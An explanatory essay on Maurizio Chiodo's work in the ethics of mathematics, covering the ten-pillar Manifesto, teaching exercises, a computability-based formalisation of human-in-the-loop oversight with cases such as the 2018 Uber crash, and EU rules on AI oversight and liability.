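The mathematics proper begins only at pillar 5, *the mathematisation of the problem*. The team chooses what to optimise and under which constraints, and asks who will be affected. If the bus system minimises total waiting time, it will save 1,000 passengers one minute each even if 30 others have to wait half an hour longer, since 1,000 minutes is more than 900. The pillar also includes a warning against misleading claims that something is "provably true". A proof that this timetable is optimal would not show whether total waiting time was the right thing to minimise.

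Under Pillar 6, *communicating and documenting your work*, the team should record its decisions and the reasons for them, so that others can take over. It should talk to experts in the field and check that somebody is listening to them. People also need a safe way to raise ethical concerns.

### Failure and feedback

Pillar 7 is *falsifiability and feedback loops*. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong, so the team first has to decide what would count as failure. Models built from theory fail in different ways from models fitted to data, and a product can fail even when its mathematics is correct. The students asked what would count as an error in a bus timetable, and whether anyone could check that the new system was better than the old one. It is best to choose between measures such as punctuality, cost and passenger numbers before seeing the results,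 because a team that chooses afterwards will probably find one that has improved.

The world may also change after the product is released, sometimes because of the product. Suppose the system moves buses away from routes with few passengers. Waits on those routes get longer and some passengers start driving, so the next data show even fewer passengers and the system cuts the service again. Its forecasts of low demand keep coming true and would pass a simple accuracy test, even though the system caused much of the decline. A team could detect this by leaving the service unchanged on some similar routes and comparing them. Under this pillar, teams should look for such loops and dampen them, and consider how a widely used product can compound small errors.

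Work on pillar 8, *explainable and safe mathematics*, continues after release. The team must be able to explain the system's outputs as well as the risks require, and build in limits and failsafes. It must also decide who will maintain the system and for how long. The students discussed how to explain timetable changes to the public.

Pillar 9, *mathematical artefacts have politics*, covers environmental harm, the treatment of workers and the people who might lose out when the product replaces something. It also covers whether a team is earning trust or using mathematics to fake it. The students considered who would suffer politically because of the new system, and how this could lose them their own jobs.

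Pillar 10, *emergency response strategies*, requires a plan that goes beyond doing more mathematics. Yasmine and Siewert write that a typical response from mathematicians is "I can prove that nothing will go wrong". People need to know their roles in advance, have someone to talk to when things get hard, and review afterwards what did and didn't work. For a bus company, the plan might include staff who can bring back the old timetable at short notice.

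### What the bus exercise can show

The exercise took over 15 hours of discussion among students of mathematics, policy, law and philosophy. By the end of the fourth pillar, they had done almost no mathematics. Yasmine and Siewert think ethical concerns are undervalued partly because discussing them takes time and can look like "not work". By their account, the pillars led the students to question the task before trying to solve it, and to notice whose knowledge they lacked.

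This is encouraging, but the students had no client, budget or deadline, and their work didn't affect real bus passengers. They had also chosen to take an advanced course on ethics. No second group tackled the same task without the pillars, so some of the improvement may have come from spending 15 hours with people from other subjects. The exercise can't show whether a company would give the pillars that much time, or drop a profitable project because of the answers.

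Chiodo and Müller (2025) described the journal version of the Manifesto as the product of nine years of work, up from seven in the preprint. They call their ideas "tried-and-tested" in universities and industry, and the Manifesto mentions their use with start-ups at Machine Intelligence Garage, but there seems to be no published account of what any start-up changed as a result. Evidence from teaching is easier to find. In early 2025 the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society planned ten sessions for its course *Responsible Development of Mathematical Works*, one for each pillar.

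### Exercises, a field guide and a triangle

Chiodo and Müller published *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* with Rehan Shah of Queen Mary University of London. It contains exercises for most standard first-year university courses and some second-year ones. Each exercise is labelled with its mathematical topic and the relevant pillars, and most have worked solutions. The longer projects have no solutions because there is usually no single right answer. Lecturers may adapt the material freely under its licence. Chiodo, Müller and Shah recommend spending five or ten minutes on ethics here and there, which they have found works better than a single hour-long block.

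In *Teaching Ethics and Sustainability in Mathematics*, Shah presented some of the exercises, including one on group theory and one on modelling military engagements with differential equations. He labelled both with pillars 1 and 9.

In their field guide, Chiodo and Müller describe another exercise, which shows how an ethical question can arise from pure number theory. Alice and Bob use RSA encryption with the same modulus *N* but different public exponents, say 3 and 5, and a colleague sends both of them the same message *m*. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees the remainders of *m*³ and *m*⁵ on division by *N*. Working modulo *N*, she squares the first and divides by the second to get *m*⁶/*m*⁵ = *m*, so she can read the message without breaking either key.

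The same method works for any two exponents with no common factor. In the field guide's short version, Eve can always decrypt the messages, but this method requires the same message to go to both people. The students must then decide whom to tell about the weakness. Chiodo and Müller ask whether the answer changes if Alice and Bob are wanted by the police and Eve is a police analyst, and whether it changes again if the arrest warrant comes from a country with a history of human rights violations.

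In the field guide, published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Chiodo and Müller try to recruit mathematicians to ethics in mathematics. They argue that the subject is interesting, tractable, non-trivial, well-defined and good, which are the qualities mathematicians look for in a research problem. For example, asking whether an algorithm is fair has led to new mathematical measures of fairness.

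The claim that the subject is well-defined is harder to defend. Chiodo and Müller compare ethical positions to sets of axioms, from which people can reason carefully to different conclusions. But mathematicians can study two incompatible sets of axioms side by side, while a team has to decide whether to release a product. Chiodo and Müller propose working towards consensus, which they compare to the way examiners agree on a PhD. They also accept Kossak's point that many ethical concerns in mathematics are not specific to it, but they see no reason for mathematicians to ignore a problem because engineers have it too.

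Pritchard (2026) writes in *Mathematics and ethics* that the field was once a niche interest and has since grown to fill "a slightly larger niche".

The field guide also names three areas of concern: mathematics as a body of knowledge, the community of people who do it, and its effects on society and the planet. In 2025 Müller, Chiodo and Meyer made these the corners of a triangle, which Chiodo explains in his course notes. Mathematicians give each concern a weight according to the time and effort they devote to it. The three weights add up to 1 and determine a point in the triangle. Someone concerned almost entirely with research sits near the mathematics corner, and someone with equal concern for all three sits in the middle.

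The triangle is meant to help people who disagree see what the others are trying to protect. After one of the paper's authors gave a talk on teaching ethics, a mathematician asked how to fit ethics into a full curriculum, a concern for mathematics. Another worried that students might turn down certain jobs and so have fewer opportunities, a concern for the community. The speaker acknowledged both concerns and suggested giving up a little of each for the sake of society. According to the paper, both questioners took this well.

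The triangle shows how people divide their effort, but not how much effort they make. Someone who spends an hour a year on each concern has the same position as someone who devotes a career equally to all three. The triangle also implies that giving more weight to one concern must mean giving less to another, although an exercise like the one on RSA can teach number theory and its consequences at the same time.

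## AI oversight and regulation at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from 2023

Chiodo moved to CSER after his post at King's College ended in 2023. The centre studies risks that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including risks from AI. His October 2026 course notes list him as an Assistant Research Professor. An older University of Cambridge profile lists him as a Research Associate, and neither source includes the date of the change. He also leads the Ethics in Mathematics Project and still teaches the ethics course.

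Much of his recent work is about who controls an automated system and who answers for the harm it does. He has co-written papers on what it would mean to lose control of AI, and on how a government might hand over power to AI while trying to solve a different crisis. In another, he uses the theory of computation from his doctorates to examine the human-in-the-loop, a person who takes part in a system's decisions while it runs. Companies and lawmakers often rely on this safeguard.

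### The person as an oracle

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller, Paul Siewert, Jean-Luc Wetherall, Zoya Yasmine and John Burden use computability theory to describe how much a human in the loop contributes. The paper came out as a preprint in May 2025 and appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

An oracle machine is a program that can query an outside source, the oracle. Formally, the oracle is a function *f*. The program writes a string *w* on a special tape, and *f*(*w*) replaces it in a single step. The definition doesn't include a method for finding *f*(*w*), and *f* may be a function that no program can compute.

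A function *g* is Turing-reducible to *f* if some program with access to *f* as an oracle can compute *g*. The program may query the oracle as often as necessary and do further work on the answers. A many-one reduction is stricter because the program queries the oracle once and must output the answer unchanged. This means *g*(*x*) = *f*(*h*(*x*)), where *h* is the computation that prepares the query.

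The halting problem shows the difference. Given an oracle that can tell whether a program runs forever, a machine can find out whether a program halts by asking the oracle and reversing the answer, which is a Turing reduction. A many-one reduction doesn't allow the reversal, so the machine would have to turn every program *P* into a program *Q* that runs forever exactly when *P* halts. Exactly one of the two would then halt, so running them side by side until one stopped would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

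The paper treats the person as the oracle and the rest of the system as the program. Chiodo and colleagues classify setups by their number of *real queries*, which are points where the person's answer can change the set of possible outputs, not counting stopping the machine. In *trivial monitoring*, there are no real queries, and the person can only stop the machine. An *endpoint action* has exactly one real query, and the answer is the output, as in a many-one reduction. An *involved interaction* has more than one, possibly with no limit set in advance, and corresponds to a Turing reduction.

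The machine that reverses the oracle's answer falls between an endpoint action and an involved interaction, because it does more work after a single query. Chiodo and colleagues leave out such intermediate cases to focus on the simplest and most complicated ones.

Their main example is a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, the planner displays one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. For an endpoint action, the planner displays several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the driver might start with "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when the driver is travelling, processes the answer, and then asks what the driver needs to bring and whether anyone else is coming. Each answer can change the next question. The planner may eventually suggest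 taking the train, or travelling on a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

### Twenty questions or a million options

The distinction between an endpoint action and an involved interaction is not sharp. Suppose the planner asks the driver 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they prefer speed to fuel economy. It could instead work out a route for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers in advance and list them all, so that the driver makes only one choice. The two approaches are almost equivalent in theory, but a driver who spent one second on each option would need about 12 days to get through the list, while answering 20 questions takes a few minutes.

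The same trick works even if later questions depend on earlier answers, as long as there are never more than 20 questions. Any system with a fixed limit on its yes-or-no questions could therefore replace them with a list. Since real conversations always end, the practical difference between the two set-ups depends more on how much a person can cope with than on computability.

Counting real queries can also be misleading. Suppose a machine has to guess *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. If it first asks whether *m* is even, that is not a real query, because either answer leaves every value of *n* possible. If it then asks whether *k* is even, that is a real query, because the two answers together show whether *n* is even. In the opposite order, only the question about *m* would count. Chiodo and colleagues use this example to show that one has to look at the whole computation.

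That is hard for an outsider to do. A company could build a system that asks many questions and ignores the answers, or that asks a person for the value of 1 + 1. No algorithm can find the real queries in every program, because whether an answer matters may depend on whether some other computation halts.

### Can a function stand in for a person?

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, as a function does. Chiodo and colleagues mention a study in which radiologists' readings of prostate scans became more pessimistic later in the day. They respond that the time can be part of the question, so a function can describe someone who gets tired or changes their mind. They call the function fixed only because developers have to design the system without knowing the person's answers or having much influence over them.

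This deals with the inconsistency, but it weakens their main argument for involved interactions. The argument is that, with a given oracle, Turing reductions solve more problems than many-one reductions. This favours involved interactions only if the person answers equally well in both set-ups. But a long series of questions can tire people, and each question may affect how they answer the next, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. Developers also influence the answers by choosing how to word and time the questions.

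The mathematics shows what an involved interaction makes possible, but it doesn't show that the interaction will be safer. Chiodo and colleagues cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that putting a person in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate.

### Five kinds of failure

To cover what the formal model leaves out, the paper sorts failures into five categories: the machine's components, the process and workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws.

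The categories grew out of ethics consultations with AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, evidently Chiodo's work for Machine Intelligence Garage UK. The developers were good at foreseeing technical failures, but they often blamed other problems on human error and said these were not their responsibility. The paper supports the categories with published research but gives no figures from the consultations.

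A fatal crash in March 2018 involved all five. An Uber test car in the US hit Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The operator had been given nothing to do for 19 minutes except keep both hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its developers had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. The system spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about a person's reaction time. The operator, who had allegedly been watching a phone, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

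Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber operator's role as trivial monitoring, because the operator could turn off the self-driving but not otherwise change the system's decisions. They count the legal outcome as the fifth failure, since the law punished the operator and not Uber. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the machine.

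People with a real decision to make can fail too. During the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, the detection system sent the cathedral's monitoring office a message that didn't say exactly where the fire was. French alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so somebody had to confirm the fire. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job, and the guard he sent climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the brigade. This was an endpoint action, but it isn't clear that an involved interaction would have gone better, because much of the trouble came from poor training, a vague message and a long climb.

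### Explaining a decision and answering for it

Chiodo and colleagues claim there is a trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. Each real query expresses part of the machine's work in terms a person can understand. A record of the questions and answers therefore splits one large black box into a chain of smaller ones, which makes an involved interaction easier to explain.

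But each answer changes what the machine does next, and each question can change how the person sees the case. The longer the chain, the harder it is to tell which step led to a bad result. Under trivial monitoring or in an endpoint action, it is clear that the person chose to use the system and then decided what to do with its output, although the process that produced the output stays hidden.

Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but they argue for it informally rather than proving it. Sometimes a record can help with both aims. If the questions stay the same whatever the answers, investigators can change one answer, rerun the program and see whether the result changes. This fails when a different answer would have led to new questions, because nobody knows how the person would have answered those. Their argument is therefore more convincing for open-ended conversations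 than for fixed questionnaires. Identifying a person's part in a decision also doesn't settle whether to hold them responsible for it. The Uber operator's part was easy to identify, but Chiodo and colleagues think it was unjust to put all the blame on the operator.

Their own remedy suggests that courts can assign responsibility without knowing exactly what caused the harm. In the UK, workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so the courts held that every employer who had materially increased the risk could be liable. Courts sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure, so an employer who accounted for 30% of the exposure paid 30%. A 2006 law then let workers recover the full amount from one employer, who could seek contributions from the others.

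Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat the companies behind automated systems in a similar way. Dividing the damages would be harder, though. Courts can measure exposure to asbestos in years, but they have no common unit for comparing a late warning with a driver's inattention.

### What European law asks of the person in the loop

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions about people that have legal or similar effects, such as refusing a loan. Unless a company has explicit consent or another specific justification, it needs meaningful human involvement in these decisions. According to guidance from the UK's data protection authority, someone must weigh up and interpret the system's output before applying it. Chiodo and colleagues equate this with an endpoint action.

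Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that month postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *The FRIA in EU AI Act* (Karathanasis, 2026) gives the same months for the related duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, with the later date for embedded systems.

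Chiodo and colleagues criticise both laws for requiring "meaningful" or "effective" oversight without specifying which set-ups provide it, and for focusing on the end of the process. Oversight under the AI Act is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights, but a bank employee who sees only a credit score can't tell whether the calculation took account of the applicant's race or religion. They want official guidance to name the set-ups and to recommend at least an endpoint action, and preferably an involved interaction.

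They support this with a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, estimated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks then decided whether to lend. The court found that the score was itself an automated decision because the banks relied on it so heavily. In the paper's terms, an apparent endpoint action had become trivial monitoring.

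Chiodo and colleagues think SCHUFA could have prevented this by asking the bank questions during the calculation, such as whether an applicant's postcode was relevant. But a bank could answer by a fixed policy, just as it could accept every score above a threshold. They acknowledge this, and reply that SCHUFA would have had a legal incentive to prevent it.

### Rules for small and big AI

*Regulating AI*, an earlier paper that Chiodo and Müller wrote with the legal scholars Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan, Lea Ossmann-Magiera and Herbert Zech, relies more on pressure from outside the system. It classifies AI by the size of its impact and the size of the team behind it. The two don't always match, since a few people can release software that millions use.

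For small systems, direct regulation is unlikely to work and often isn't necessary, so they propose forms of strict liability. This makes operators pay for the harm their AI causes even if nobody can show that they were careless, which gives them a reason to prevent it. It also avoids some disputes over who made which mistake, although a victim would normally still have to show that the system caused the harm. Strict liability is a weaker deterrent for a small team that couldn't pay for the damage, unless the law also requires the team to buy insurance.

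For big systems, *Regulating AI* recommends constant monitoring. People would test and judge random samples of what a system does, and operators would accumulate penalty points. The aim is to control a system's impact before it does large-scale and especially systematic harm, and sampling suits this aim well. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in a million, the sample has to be about 3 million for the same chance, so the method would be much weaker against very rare disasters.

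Both proposals regulate what AI does rather than what it is, so they should still apply as the technology changes. Chiodo and his co-authors conclude that liability law, platform regulation and the AI Act already provide some of the legal tools, but that lawmakers should consider more tailored rules.

### The Primer and the people who build AI

Chiodo's latest work is the Primer, dated 7 October 2026, which sets out in full the Cambridge course he designed for undergraduate and master's students in mathematics. The notes are also meant for lecturers elsewhere, who can select and rearrange the self-contained case studies, activities and analyses. Chiodo considers the material highly relevant to computer science, physics and engineering as well.

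Lecture 4 disputes the idea that algorithms are impartial. One example is PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, in which a page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it. The equations for these scores may have more than one solution. To get a unique ranking, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page added a chance that someone browsing the web stops following links and jumps to a random page. They usually set this chance at 15%, a figure that Chiodo calls somewhat arbitrary.

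Such choices matter more when an algorithm is used to assess people. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS disputed ProPublica's conclusion that the program was biased.

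Part of the difficulty is that mathematical definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A test flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't, so its error rates are the same for both groups. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 40 will reoffend. In the second it flags 32, of whom only 16 will. The test is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means equally reliable flags.

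Chiodo asks students to imagine that a rejected job applicant sues a company for discrimination, and the company proves that its algorithm is fair by one of these definitions. The proof may be correct, but it relies on a definition that somebody chose. He worries that the authority of mathematics would make the algorithm almost impossible to challenge in court.

In Lecture 5, Chiodo asks who is accountable when an algorithm does harm. Students usually answer that only its users could be. He distinguishes criminal accountability, which can mean prison, from civil accountability, which usually means paying compensation. A developer cleared by the courts may still face moral accountability, which covers a damaged reputation and having to live with what one has done.

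Obeying a manager is not always a defence. For the crimes it covers, the International Criminal Court accepts superior orders as a defence only if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Very little software work could come before that court, so the rule is more useful as a warning than as a guide to workplace law.

Chiodo's first example of designers facing legal action is James Mitchell and John Jessen, psychologists who devised interrogation techniques for the CIA, including waterboarding. Two former prisoners and the estate of a third sued them. Mitchell and Jessen had not directly interrogated the two survivors, but a judge allowed the case to go to trial, and they settled in August 2017. The example is only partly convincing, because a settlement doesn't establish that they were liable, and interrogation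 techniques are algorithms only in a loose sense.

The AI Act is more relevant. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one. Providers have legal duties even if they never use the system, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Chiodo concludes that people can be legally accountable even if they only "did the mathematics and/or wrote the code". This is true of someone who sells a system they have built. But the provider is often a company, and a mathematician who works there would not normally have to pay its fine.

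The lecture ends with an exercise about a developer who allegedly copied 40,000 profile pictures from the dating app Tinder in 2017. He wanted to train an AI to tell men from women, and he put the pictures online for others to use. Students consider the developer, three companies, the users in the pictures and the roughly 300 people who downloaded them. Chiodo gives no verdict, because the answer depends on where the people and the data were, which laws applied and what damage anyone suffered. He suggests that students discuss the case with a lawyer, a philosopher or an ethicist, and many students tell him they have never spoken to one.
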